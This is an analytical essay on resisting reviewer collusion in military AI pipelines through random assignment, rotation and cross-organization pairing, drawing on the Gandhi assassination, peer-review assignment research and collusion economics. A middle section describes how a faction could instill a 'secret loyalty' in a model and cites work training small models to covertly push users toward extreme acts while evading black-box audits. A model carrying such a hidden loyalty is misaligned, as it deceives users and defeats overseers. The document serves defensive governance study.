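# Pairing Reviewers to Resist Collusion in Military AI Development: Random Assignment, Rotation and Separate Organizations

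## How shared loyalties defeat a two-person rule

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to act together before a sensitive step can go ahead. Its best-known use is in the custody of nuclear weapons. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the US Air Force as saying that the rule is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. In Titan II missile silos, two keys had to be turned at the same time to launch the missile, and their switches were too far apart for one person to work both.

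Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend similar rules for advanced AI models, including those that governments and armed forces use. Two reviewers must approve a change to the model before it goes ahead. They come from a pool of everyone with the clearance and qualifications to review that kind of change. This stops a saboteur who acts alone, but whether it stops a group depends on which two people review the change.

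### The assassination of Indira Gandhi

In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent the army into the Golden Temple in Amritsar, Sikhism's holiest site, to drive out armed separatists. The operation damaged a shrine inside the complex and angered many Sikhs who had nothing to do with the separatists. Gandhi's bodyguards were Delhi policemen, and some of them were Sikhs.

Indira Gandhi's intelligence chiefs saw the danger. Raman, who ran the Sikh extremism desk at India's foreign intelligence agency at the time, writes in *The Assassination of Indira Gandhi* (2020) that one of the first decisions after the temple operation was to move every Sikh officer discreetly out of close-protection work. The officers returned after Gandhi learned of the move and expressed misgivings. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, describes a milder proposal to post Sikh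 guards only on the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused that too, asking "How can I claim to be secular" if her own house shut out people from one community. According to TIME (2013), she kept the guards as a demonstration of her faith in India's unity.

Her security adviser, R. N. Kao, settled for a pairing rule. According to Raman, Kao ordered that no Sikh officer should normally be close to her without a non-Sikh officer alongside.

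On the morning of 31 October 1984, two Sikh policemen, Sub-Inspector Beant Singh and Constable Satwant Singh, were on duty together at the gate between Indira Gandhi's house and her office. They shot her as she walked towards it. The Supreme Court judgment *Kehar Singh & Ors vs State (Delhi Admn.)* (Oza, 1988) describes how they came to be there. Beant Singh had exchanged duties with another sub-inspector. Satwant Singh, due at a different post, had claimed to have dysentery and so obtained the sentry booth by the gate, which was near a latrine. The Telegraph, an Indian newspaper whose account was reprinted for US government analysts in *The Gandhi Assassination* (Makeig, 1984), reported that his original post was on the outer cordon. The perimeter proposal would have put him there too, and one false excuse was enough to get him moved inside.

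The plotters got around the pairing rule by changing the duty roster. Each swap was a small favor of the kind any police post grants, but together they produced the pair that Kao's order was supposed to prevent. The Telegraph inferred from the suspensions that followed that an assistant commissioner had agreed to Satwant Singh's move. In a review system, this officer's counterpart is the assigner, meaning the person, office or software that decides which reviewers get which change. A pairing rule works only if the assigner enforces it. Enforcement here was probably weak from the start. Raman complains of crossed lines of command in the Delhi Police. Bunn and Sagan quote the officer in charge of Gandhi's personal security, who said afterwards that his reorganization had been aimed at outside attackers and that nobody had foreseen an attempt from within. Raman's superiors had foreseen one,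 but the warning seems not to have reached the people who ran the gate, or not to have changed what they did.

The case does not fully match a two-person rule because either man could have fired alone. A loyal partner could at most have witnessed the shooting and tried to stop it. A rule requiring two approvals is stricter, since one signature is not enough.

Raman thinks sorting the guards by religion would have been the answer. He calls it a rule of prudence and points out that the US Secret Service for many years did not use Black officers as presidential bodyguards. That precedent also shows the harm of the method, which puts a whole community under suspicion because of a few members whom nobody can name. Religion was also a crude guide to who was in the plot. The prosecution charged Balbir Singh, one of a number of Sikh officers at the residence, and two courts sentenced him to death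 before the Supreme Court acquitted him. Oza wrote that being a Sikh did not make him a party to the conspiracy. The same judgment upheld the conviction of Kehar Singh, who was an uncle of Beant Singh's wife and worked in a government supply office, not in the guard.

Personal trust also failed to protect Gandhi, since Beant Singh was a long-serving guard and a favorite of hers. Surveillance failed too. Raman writes that Indian agencies intercepted many telephone calls among separatists that year and heard plenty of abuse of Gandhi but no specific plot to kill her.

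A military AI program would have even less information about which reviewers might collude. The danger there is a faction, a group inside an institution that shares a loyalty or goal and would approve changes that serve it. A faction can form around a commander, a political party or a grievance, and personnel files don't record who belongs to one.

### What the rule assumes, and how the assumption fails

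The arithmetic behind a two-person rule is attractive. Suppose that each reviewer would wrongly approve a harmful change one time in a hundred (an invented figure). If their lapses are independent, both will approve it one time in ten thousand. If the lapses are correlated, the chance is larger. Writing *p* for each reviewer's chance of wrongly approving and *ρ* for the correlation between the two decisions, the chance that both approve is

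*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.01, a correlation of 0.1 raises the risk that both reviewers go wrong from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. With a correlation of 1, the risk is 1 in 100, and the second reviewer adds no protection. Almost all of the protection comes from the two people being unlikely to go wrong together, and that can fail in at least four ways.

Shared loyalty caused the failure in the Gandhi case. It makes it easy for reviewers to collude, that is, to agree openly or tacitly to approve what they should refuse. Two members of the same faction may not even need to discuss a change, because each can recognize that it serves their cause and sign off on it.

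A common superior can also defeat a two-person rule, even when the reviewers have no cause in common. This is the lowest official who can order, promote or dismiss both of them. Two captains in one office may have a common superior one level up, while an army officer and a navy officer may have none below the top of the defense ministry. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives at AI companies because senior leaders can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. They were writing about civilian firms, and the pressure on a reviewer is presumably greater in a military hierarchy, where disobeying an order can be a crime.

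Long acquaintance weakens a two-person rule more gradually. People who review each other's work for years come to trust each other, learn which favors a partner will return, and may become reluctant to report a colleague. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and warned fellow union members of what would happen if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of those union members did. Loyalty to a coworker is only one possible reason, since reporting a colleague is also a lot of trouble.

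Coercion can defeat a two-person rule even when both people are loyal. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves took two managers' families hostage and forced the managers to help. As Bunn and Sagan point out, no background check can prevent people from acting to protect their families.

Security professionals tend to discount the risk of insiders conspiring. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, most nuclear security experts rated a single insider a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to several insiders acting together. Yet insider conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the cases in one database of crimes. Those cases include only crimes that were discovered, mostly outside the nuclear field, so they don't give a rate for an AI program, but they make conspiracy hard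 to dismiss as a freak event.

### Where a model pipeline needs approvals

A model pipeline is the chain of steps that produces a deployed model: data, training, grading of outputs, testing, release and updates. One example is the pipeline for a model that summarizes intelligence reports for a headquarters.

Staff first collect the text the model will learn from and filter out bad material. Anyone who can add to the collection or loosen a filter can influence what the model becomes, so both kinds of change need a reviewer's approval. Computers then train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text well. A reviewer should approve the data and settings that go into the run. Banerjee and Aarne note that checking the run while it is under way is harder, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed reference version to compare them with.

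Next, people or other models grade the outputs, and the model learns from the grades. Whoever writes the grading instructions decides what counts as a good summary, so changes to those instructions also need approval. Most of the material at this stage is private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to tamper with it, and Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less rigorously than the bulk text. The model is then tested, and somebody must approve the tests and the pass mark. At release, one approval puts the model into service, and a separate check confirms that the running version is the one that passed. Updates then send parts of the model back through the same steps, often in small pieces that a busy reviewer could easily approve without checking carefully.

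Banerjee and Aarne ask for more than one person to authorize three of these points: changes to datasets, updates to the filters, and deployment. The same reasoning applies to training settings, grading instructions and tests, because a faction blocked at one step would look for another.

### What a faction would gain

A faction that can reliably get its changes approved has captured the review process. The worst thing it could then do is give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, deliberately instilled, to advance the interests of a particular person or group. *AI Integrity* gives examples of what compromised models might do in government service. A system used by intelligence analysts might consistently underestimate an adversary, or an autonomous drone might fail to engage targets that carry a certain marking. A human conspiracy has to keep its members willing and silent, but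 a faction that got such a model into service would need no further recruits, because every copy would carry the loyalty.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) have already built a limited version of a secretly loyal AI. They trained small open models of three sizes to favor one politician by encouraging users towards extreme acts on that politician's behalf. The models did this only in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the test conversations meant to bring it out, and almost never when the conversation concerned a different politician.

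Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outsider would, looking only at the models' outputs. When the auditor did not know whom a model served, five standard techniques found nothing on any model, even if the auditor knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. Naming the politician helped a little. The highest success rate for any technique on any model was then 17 percent, and many rates were zero. An automated auditing tool could not reliably tell the loyal models from unmodified ones unless it was given both the politician's name and the circumstances.

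Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor checked three training mixtures, each with less planted material than the last. It gave its highest suspicion rating to seven, five and three samples, of which five, three and one were planted. These counts are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attack might get past this check too. Their models were also small, and the loyalty appeared less reliably outside the kind of conversation they had trained it on, which may have made it harder for auditors to find. Still, data inspection was the more promising check, and it happens when reviewers approve data, so a faction that holds both reviewer positions controls it.

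*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that governance and public scrutiny may cope with loyalties that a developer states openly, but that secret loyalties are designed to evade such oversight and so call for technical solutions. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though such a habit can arise without anyone intending it. The case for technical solutions is strongest for finished models. While a model is still being built, people have to approve the changes that would make it disloyal, and choosing those people is a matter of governance.

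### Three ways of choosing the pair

Random assignment chooses the reviewers for each change by lot from the pool, which keeps a faction from arranging for its own members to review a change together and leaves a blackmailer unsure whom to threaten. Rotation moves reviewers regularly so that no pair works together for long, which makes it harder for them to become familiar enough to trade favors or keep quiet for each other. Cross-organization pairing requires the two reviewers to come from different services, agencies, companies or branches of government, so any one superior or local loyalty is less likely to influence both.

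None of these measures requires anyone to judge what an individual reviewer believes, the judgment that went wrong around Gandhi.

Very little of the evidence on how well these pairing methods work comes from military AI. Most comes from probability and economic theory, laboratory experiments, field studies of inspectors, auditors and bank examiners, cross-country data on armed forces, case reports of insiders who colluded, and the law on when one public body is independent of another. Approval practice at AI developers is the closest comparison in subject matter, but most of those developers are civilian companies.

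## The odds that a faction fills both seats

Suppose a military AI program has a pool of 40 reviewers for one kind of change, 20 from the army and 20 from the navy. Each change needs approval from two of them. Eight of the 40 belong to a faction, and nobody outside the faction knows who they are. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any pool.

For simplicity, we assume that faction members approve whatever serves the faction and that every other reviewer spots and refuses any harmful change. Real reviewers miss some harmful changes, so the real risks would be higher than those below.

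### Where the faction's members serve

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs. That makes 780 pairs in the pool and 28 in the faction, so a lottery over the whole pool picks two faction members 28 times in 780, or 3.6 percent of the time. For panels of any size, Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, gives the general formula. If a lottery picks *c* people from *n*, and a faction has *m* members, the chance of getting exactly *x* of them is

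C(*m*, *x*) · C(*n* − *m*, *c* − *x*) / C(*n*, *c*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The risk climbs faster than the faction grows. Four members would fill both seats 0.8 percent of the time, and 16 members 15 percent of the time.

Suppose that all eight faction members are army officers. If the army reviews its own changes, both reviewers come from the faction in 28 of 190 possible pairs, or 14.7 percent. If each service must supply one reviewer, the faction can never fill both seats.

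Cross-service pairing does slightly worse than the plain lottery when the faction has four members in each service. The chance of a factional pair is then 4/20 × 4/20, or 4.0 percent. If the first reviewer is one of the army's four faction members, three remain among the other 19 army reviewers (15.8 percent), but the navy still has four among 20 (20 percent). A plain lottery might take the second reviewer from either service, while the cross-service rule always takes the second reviewer from the navy, where the chance of picking a faction member is higher.

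| Faction members in army and navy | Both reviewers from the army | One reviewer from each service |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 14.7% | 0% |
| 7 and 1 | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| 6 and 2 | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 and 3 | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 4 and 4 | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The plain lottery gives a faction a 3.6 percent chance of filling both seats in every row. Cross-service pairing gives lower odds when at least six of the eight members are in the same service, and otherwise its odds are higher by less than half a percentage point. If faction membership were unrelated to service, the two methods would give equal odds on average. The case for cross-service pairing therefore depends on factions clustering within one service, for instance around a commander or a base. A faction that knows the rule has a reason to recruit in the other service, though that is presumably harder and riskier than recruiting close colleagues.

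### What repeated attempts do

The 3.6 percent risk applies to a single change. If the faction keeps submitting harmful changes and each one gets a new random pair of reviewers, the chance that at least one of *k* changes gets two reviewers from the faction is 1 − (1 − 0.036)^*k*, or 52 percent after 20 attempts.

So a lottery protects a model only if refusals cost the faction something. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a refusal exposes the faction and ends its campaign. Each attempt then leads to success, exposure or another attempt, and the chance of succeeding before exposure is

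*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*].

If refusals never expose the faction (*d* = 0), it eventually succeeds. If one refusal in ten exposes it, its chance of success is 27 percent. If half of them do, that chance falls to 7 percent. Getting *d* that high would be difficult, because reviewers often refuse honest changes for being clumsy or badly documented, and investigating every refusal would make engineers afraid to submit anything. It would help if reviewers recorded whether a change seemed careless or suspicious, and if later reviewers could see earlier refusals of similar changes.

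A patient faction might avoid refusals by submitting harmless changes until a draw gave its members both seats, which would take about 28 changes on average. It could then revise the last of these changes to include something harmful. To prevent this, the program has to freeze the text of a change before the draw and treat any later revision as a new change with a new draw.

### The power to block

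A faction may also want to block changes, such as a stricter test that would expose what it has done to a model. Under a two-person rule, one reviewer can do this by refusing approval. A random pair from the pool includes at least one faction member in 284 of 780 cases, or 36 percent of the time, about ten times the chance that the faction fills both seats.

Reducing the chance of a factional pair raises the chance of a pair with a potential blocker. If eight of 40 reviewers belong to the faction and everyone is equally likely to serve, a pair contains 0.4 faction members on average. That average is the sum of the 36.4 percent chance of at least one faction member and the 3.6 percent chance of two. Keeping faction members apart can't change the average, so it spreads them over more pairs. If all eight are in the army, cross-service pairing cuts the chance of a factional pair to zero and raises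 the chance of a potential blocker to 40 percent.

Adding a third reviewer makes the trade steeper if all three must agree. Letting two out of three decide goes the other way.

| Approvals needed | Faction can approve alone | Faction can block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 3.6% | 36% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.6% | 50% |
| 2 of 3 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The best row depends on which error is worse. For a change that could plant a secret loyalty, a wrongful approval seems much worse than a delay, which favors unanimity. For an urgent fix to a model already in service, a wrongful refusal could be more dangerous. Allowing an appeal to a second pair would let most honest changes pass, since both pairs would include a faction member only about 13 percent of the time, but it would also create a second opportunity for harmful changes to be approved.

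### Matching expertise without becoming predictable

A plain lottery doesn't account for reviewers' expertise. If only ten of the 40 reviewers understand grading instructions, and five of those ten belong to the faction, a lottery among the ten picks two faction members 22 percent of the time. Drawing from all 40 instead would assign many changes to reviewers who can't judge them.

Large computer science conferences have the same problem with thousands of papers at once. Their software scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, based partly on the reviewer's past work and partly on "bids", the reviewer's stated preferences for what to read. It then picks the assignment with the highest total score. Colluding reviewers exploit this by bidding on each other's papers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents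 an assignment method that limits the effect of such bids.

Their method first works out a table of probabilities. Write *S*(*r*, *j*) for how well reviewer *r* matches paper *j*, and *F*(*r*, *j*) for the probability that *r* gets *j*. The software chooses *F* to maximize the expected match,

Σ *S*(*r*, *j*) · *F*(*r*, *j*), summed over all reviewers and papers,

subject to these limits:

- 0 ≤ *F*(*r*, *j*) ≤ 1, because each entry is a probability.
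- Σ *F*(*r*, *j*) over all papers ≤ *k*, so that no reviewer has more than *k* papers.
- Σ *F*(*r*, *j*) over all reviewers = *ℓ*, so that each paper has exactly *ℓ* reviewers.
- *F*(*r*, *j*) ≤ *Q*(*r*, *j*), a cap that the organizers set on the chance of any reviewer getting any paper.
- Σ *F*(*r*, *j*) over the reviewers of any one institution ≤ 1, for every paper.

This is a linear program, meaning the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve such problems quickly, even very large ones.

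The software then turns the probabilities into an actual assignment. It finds a loop of reviewers and papers linked by probabilities between 0 and 1, and shifts probability around the loop, raising one and lowering the next, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. It picks the direction of the shift at random, with odds that leave every reviewer's overall chance unchanged, and repeats until the assignment is complete. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why the order of the shifts matters. Two reviewers from the same region each have a 50 percent chance of getting a paper. Separate coin tosses would pick both a quarter of the time. If the software raises one reviewer's chance by as much as it lowers the other's, it always picks exactly one.

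The institutional limit works for the same reason. If a paper's expected number of reviewers from one institution is above 1, some draws must include two of them. If it is at most 1, the loops can always round it to zero or one. Limiting pairs by institution therefore only requires limiting a sum of individual probabilities, which a linear program can handle.

Organizers might also want to keep particular people apart, such as two officers who once served in the same unit. This requires limiting the chance that two people are assigned together, which the table *F* doesn't contain. Jecmen and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They showed that a fast method would also solve three-dimensional matching, a classic hard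 problem of forming trios from three lists, using only permitted trios and nobody twice. Here, each trio consists of two reviewers and a paper.

This hardness matters less for a small military pool. When only one change needs review, an official can list all 780 pairs, strike out the forbidden ones and draw from the rest. Assignment becomes difficult when many changes compete for the same reviewers.

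Jecmen and colleagues measured how much expertise their method sacrifices, using matching scores reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, with 911 papers, 2,435 reviewers and three reviewers per paper. Capping every reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50 percent kept 90.8 percent of the highest possible total matching score. They then sorted the reviewers into groups of 15 to represent institutions and barred members of the same group from reviewing the same paper, which did not lower the score further. Even with only three groups of 811, separation kept 99.1 percent of the score achieved with the cap alone.

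Those last two results probably make institutional separation look better than it would be in practice. The data did not include real affiliations, so the test grouped reviewers at random, and each group had a fair mix of skills. Real institutions specialize. If nearly everyone who understands a targeting model works for the air force, the loss from requiring one reviewer from elsewhere will be much larger than 1 percent. The pool also has to be big enough for the cap. With three reviewers per paper, a 10 percent cap needs at least 30 eligible people, and one of the other conferences in the test had 24.

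A more serious limitation here is that the cap limits each person's chance of selection but not a faction's combined chance. In the pool of 40, suppose that the eight faction members are also the eight best matches for some change, or have made themselves look that way. Under a 25 percent cap, the software could give each of them a 25 percent chance of selection. Those chances add up to two, the number of seats, so both reviewers would come from the faction every time. (A plain lottery gives everyone a 5 percent chance, the lowest cap that a pool of 40 can meet.) Separation by service would prevent this if all eight were in the army, but not if they were spread over both services. A faction gains more from collecting the right credentials when the method puts more weight on expertise.

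Colluders at conferences can already improve their chances of reviewing a partner's paper. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) simulated a conference in which strangers recruit each other online to trade favorable reviews. A reviewer who placed no bid had a 0.3 percent chance of being assigned a partner's paper. A colluder who hid the bid among honest bids, worked in a ring and tailored a publication record to match the paper got it 67 percent of the time. Capped random assignment cut that to 31 percent while keeping 96.8 percent of the match quality among honest reviewers. It also prevented colluders from telling whether a partner who wasn't assigned their paper had kept the deal.

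Randomness alone doesn't keep associates apart. Cui and colleagues compared several methods on an artificial conference of 20,000 papers. The ordinary best-match method assigned 163 pairs of past co-authors to the same paper, and the randomized method with caps, set loosely at 90 percent, assigned 172. Their own method adds penalties for assigning co-authors or people from the same region to the same paper. It left 21 pairs of past co-authors, took about 18 minutes and lowered match quality by 2.6 percent. An exact method that the AI conference AAAI had used in 2021 left none, but it took almost five hours and produced an assignment with no randomness. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, used a randomized method in 2024 and 2025.

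Catching colluders after reviewers have chosen their own work seems to be beyond the usual tools, at least when bids and authorship are the only evidence, though it would be simpler than controlling who reviews what. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested established fraud-detection algorithms on rings of colluders planted in two sets of conference bids. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31 percent. In one of the two datasets, rings that escaped detection were assigned up to 30 percent of their members' papers.

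### Reviewers who review each other

In a model pipeline, the people who review changes often write them too. At a minimum, they should not review their own work. If one of the eight faction members wrote the harmful change and is excluded from the lottery, the chance that both seats go to the other seven is 2.8 percent, compared with 3.6 percent when all eight are eligible.

Two people can still trade approvals if each reviews the other's changes. Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2021), in *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible*, call this a review cycle of length two. The same trade works in longer cycles, where A reviews B, B reviews C, and C reviews A. Using the ICLR 2018 papers and treating authors as the reviewers, they found that cycles often form without anyone arranging them. In best-match assignments for 900 papers, 32 percent of reviewers and 15 percent of papers were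 in a cycle of length two. Adding more reviewers who were also authors put more papers into cycles.

Finding an assignment without short cycles is NP-hard in general but was easy in practice. An exact solver removed all two-person cycles and lowered match quality by at most 0.8 percent on average. A quick greedy method, which fills one seat at a time and swaps reviewers when it can't fill one, always found a solution. It lowered match quality by about 3 percent, whether it banned cycles of two, three or four people.

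The rule seems worth having because its drawbacks are so small, but it only stops people who need something in return. A ring can get around a ban on two-person cycles by adding a member, and in their simulation Xing and Brian found that cycle-free assignment prevented only about a fifth of collusive assignments. Members of a political faction may not want a favor back, because they want the harmful change itself. A military program would also have to check past reviews, since its changes arrive one by one. If A approved B's change last week, the software should not send A's next change to B.

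### How Venice elected its doge

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice combined lotteries, large majorities and separation by family to choose its doge, a head of state who served for life. The process had ten rounds. Lots first cut the Great Council, the assembly of the ruling families, to 30 men and then to nine. The nine elected 40, and lots cut these to 12. The 12 elected 25, and lots left nine. The nine elected 45, lots left 11, and the 11 elected the 41 men who chose the doge. The winner needed at least 25 of their votes. In the earlier elections, each new member needed the approval of about three-quarters of the voters. No two members of one family could sit in the same group, a rule similar to the conference software's limit on reviewers from the same institution.

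In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) calculated how the procedure affected a faction's chances of winning. They assumed two factions that always vote as blocs, and left out the family rule because they had no data on family sizes. By their formula, a faction with a fifth of a large electorate, the same share as eight reviewers among 40, would elect its candidate about 7 percent of the time. The same faction would never win a simple majority vote, and would win 20 percent of the time if a single ballot were drawn from an urn. It would be more likely to delay an election than to win one. In about a quarter of elections, neither faction would have the required majority in at least one college, and the two would have to bargain.

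The extra rounds raised the minority's chance of winning. That may have helped keep peace among Venetian families, but a two-person rule is meant to do the opposite, since the minority in a review pool may be the faction. The Venetian system's protection against bribery does carry over to choosing reviewers. In a direct vote, a briber can decide the result by buying a few votes near the threshold. Molinari argues that lots weaken the incentive to do this, because each bought vote then changes the odds only slightly. A briber in Venice also couldn't know in advance who would sit in the final college.

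Much of the complexity was unnecessary, since Mowbray and Gollmann describe a seven-round version with almost identical odds. They suspect that the long ritual was partly "security theatre", a public show that the oligarchs took the choice seriously. The procedure's weakest point was the person who drew the lots. From 1328 this was a boy picked outside St Mark's Basilica, and a faction could have trained a boy and planted him there.

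Drawing lots also could not widen the pool of candidates. Of the 75 doges elected under these rules, 70 came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. A lottery is also only as fair as the groups it draws from. Genoa, a rival republic, rebuilt its constitution in 1528 around 28 equally represented groups of nobles and its own mixture of votes, nominations and lots. In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulated that system using data on the Genoese nobility of the time and found it so heavily biased that it could not have brought the nobles to agree.

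## What economic theory says about deals between reviewers

When a faction's members are already willing to approve each other's changes, the lottery's odds determine how often they get both seats. But reviewers who belong to no faction may also collude if they gain from it. An engineer could offer a reviewer a favor for an easy approval, or two reviewers could agree to approve each other's work without proper scrutiny. Economists have studied deals like these since the 1980s, mostly in firms, tax offices and regulatory agencies.

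### What it costs to make a reviewer report

In the standard model, which the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986, a principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. In a military AI program, these would be the program's leadership, an engineer who submits a change, and a reviewer.

In the model, as Mookherjee (2009) explains it in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, the agent's productivity is either high or low, and the principal can't see which. A highly productive agent could slack off and blame low productivity, so the principal has to pay a bonus to get full effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that productivity is high, and with that proof the principal no longer needs to pay the bonus. To keep the bonus, the agent would pay the supervisor to hide the proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing.

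Call the agent's stake *s*, meaning what the agent loses if the supervisor reports, and call the supervisor's reward for reporting *r*. The agent would pay anything up to *s* for silence, so the supervisor prefers to report only if

*r* > *s*.

The condition is this demanding because Tirole assumes that side deals work perfectly. The supervisor and the agent can enforce their bargain, the principal can't see it, and a bribe is worth as much to the supervisor as it costs the agent. Favors probably transfer value less efficiently than money. If the agent gives up 1 to do a favor worth only *k* to the supervisor, a reward above *ks* is enough.

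The principal can raise the supervisor's reward or lower the stake, and in Tirole's solution does both. A larger reward makes the supervisor's income depend more on whether they happen to find proof, so a cautious supervisor wants extra pay for the risk. Lowering the stake means giving the agent a smaller bonus, so the agent makes less effort. For a military model the stake might be very large, since a faction that controlled the model's loyalty could gain more than any ministry would pay a reviewer. Lowering the stake therefore looks more practical, for instance by limiting how much of the model any one change can affect.

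In an earlier working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) points out that hidden payments are rarely made in money, because money leaves evidence. A foreman who covers for the workers gets a quiet workshop in return. A defense contractor hires an official it once dealt with, and can always say that the official was talented. No court enforces such bargains, so they usually depend on the two parties continuing to deal with each other. Tirole concludes that organizations may want to keep working relationships short, and that making supervisors switch agents fairly often is a step towards curbing favors. His examples include France's elite corps of civil servants, who move between organizations, and journals that keep their referees anonymous. In the notation above, rotation works by lowering *k*.

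*An anti corruption mechansim* (Jellal, 2012) gives another reason to rotate people. In its version of the model, collusion is more likely when the agent knows the supervisor's preferences, which presumably take time to learn.

All of this assumes that the principal is honest. Tirole notes that the upper levels of a hierarchy can also collude with each other, and he gives conscript armies as an example because conscripts serve temporarily while their superiors stay. If a program's leaders belong to the faction, nobody is left to pay the reward.

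### Setting one reviewer against another

Firms can check their own auditors by occasionally bringing in an outside one. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, compare an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, with an external one, who costs money but never colludes. The best contract may send the external auditor at random. They also found that harsher penalties have a drawback, because a manager will offer a larger bribe to avoid them, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

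The incorruptible outsider is a convenient assumption, but a classified program may have no outsider to call on. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) drops the assumption. In its model, both supervisors can be bribed, and the principal pays each to expose the other. Kofman and Lawarrée had in mind organizations such as the US tax service, which can't show tax returns to auditors from outside the Treasury.

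If the agent's stake is 10, the agent can afford a bribe of at most 5 for each supervisor. If only one supervisor reports the truth, that supervisor gets a reward of 6 and the other suffers a penalty of 6. A supervisor's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other supervisor reports | The other supervisor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0 | 6 |
| Stay silent | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 |

Reporting pays more in both columns, even though the two supervisors would earn more if they both stayed silent. The principal deliberately created this prisoner's dilemma, which works whenever the reward and the penalty are both larger than the bribe. However, the reward can't be larger than the agent's whole stake, or the agent and a supervisor could stage a discovery and split the money.

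Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether the principal could use the second only sometimes, as a spot-checker. The simple version fails, however heavy the penalty, because if everyone expects everyone else to take the bribe, nobody expects to be penalized. The scheme works if the principal sometimes tells the spot-checker that another supervisor has already approved the agent's report. A spot-checker who has been told this, and sees that the report is false, can be sure of collecting the reward by exposing it, and so will demand a bribe at least as large. The agent doesn't know which spot-checkers have been told and can't afford to pay all of them that much. If the stake is 10, half of the approvals are spot-checked and half of the spot-checkers are told, then by their formulas a reward of 9 and a penalty above 21 are enough.

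Each of these results requires that the supervisors see the truth perfectly and can prove it, but a reviewer who refuses a change to a military model may have only a suspicion. The results also require that the supervisors can't talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée think this is reasonable when the principal can draw on a very large pool of supervisors, as a government might, but it seems doubtful for 40 cleared people who share a building. They add that repeating the game makes collusion more likely.

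Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, consider dividing the oversight of a firm among self-interested regulators. A regulator who monitors only part of what the firm does has less discretion to abuse, and competition between regulators makes collusion easier to prevent. They show this for side offers that the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. In a model pipeline, one reviewer could handle data and another could handle grading instructions. But if a program splits its reviewers this way without hiring more, each subject will have only one reviewer, and a two-person rule requires two people to review the same change.

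### How often partners meet again

Repetition helps colluders because it lets them punish each other. Suppose two reviewers on duty together can each do the other a favor by approving a change without checking it properly. A favor is worth 3 to the reviewer who receives it and takes effort and risk worth 1 from the reviewer who does it (these numbers are invented). If both do the favor, each gains 2, and if both refuse, each gets 0. If only one does it, that reviewer loses 1 and the other gains 3. In a single round, each reviewer therefore does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

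Now suppose the rounds continue, and each is worth 0.9 of the one before because people are impatient and may leave. Each reviewer helps until the other cheats, then never helps that person again. For a fixed pair, helping forever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 20, while cheating is worth 3 once. The deal therefore holds, and would hold even if each round were worth only a third of the one before.

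Suppose instead that every round gives each reviewer a random partner from a pool of *N* people, and that only the victim remembers who cheated. Cheating gains 1 now and costs 2 whenever the same two people meet again. They meet with probability 1/(*N* − 1) in each round, and all future rounds together are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. The expected cost of cheating is

2 × 9 / (*N* − 1) = 18 / (*N* − 1).

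With 19 people, the expected loss from cheating equals the gain of 1. In any larger pool, the gain exceeds the expected loss, so nobody can rely on a favor being returned, and the deal fails. In the pool of 40 used earlier, the expected loss is only 0.46. But if only ten of those people understand grading instructions, reviews of changes to those instructions rotate among just those ten. The expected loss is then 2, and the deal holds. A small cleared pool can therefore undo much of the benefit of rotation.

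The limit of 19 people depends heavily on how patient the reviewers are. If they value each round at 0.95 of the one before, the limit rises to 39, and at 0.98 it rises to 99. Career officers who expect to serve together for decades might well be that patient.

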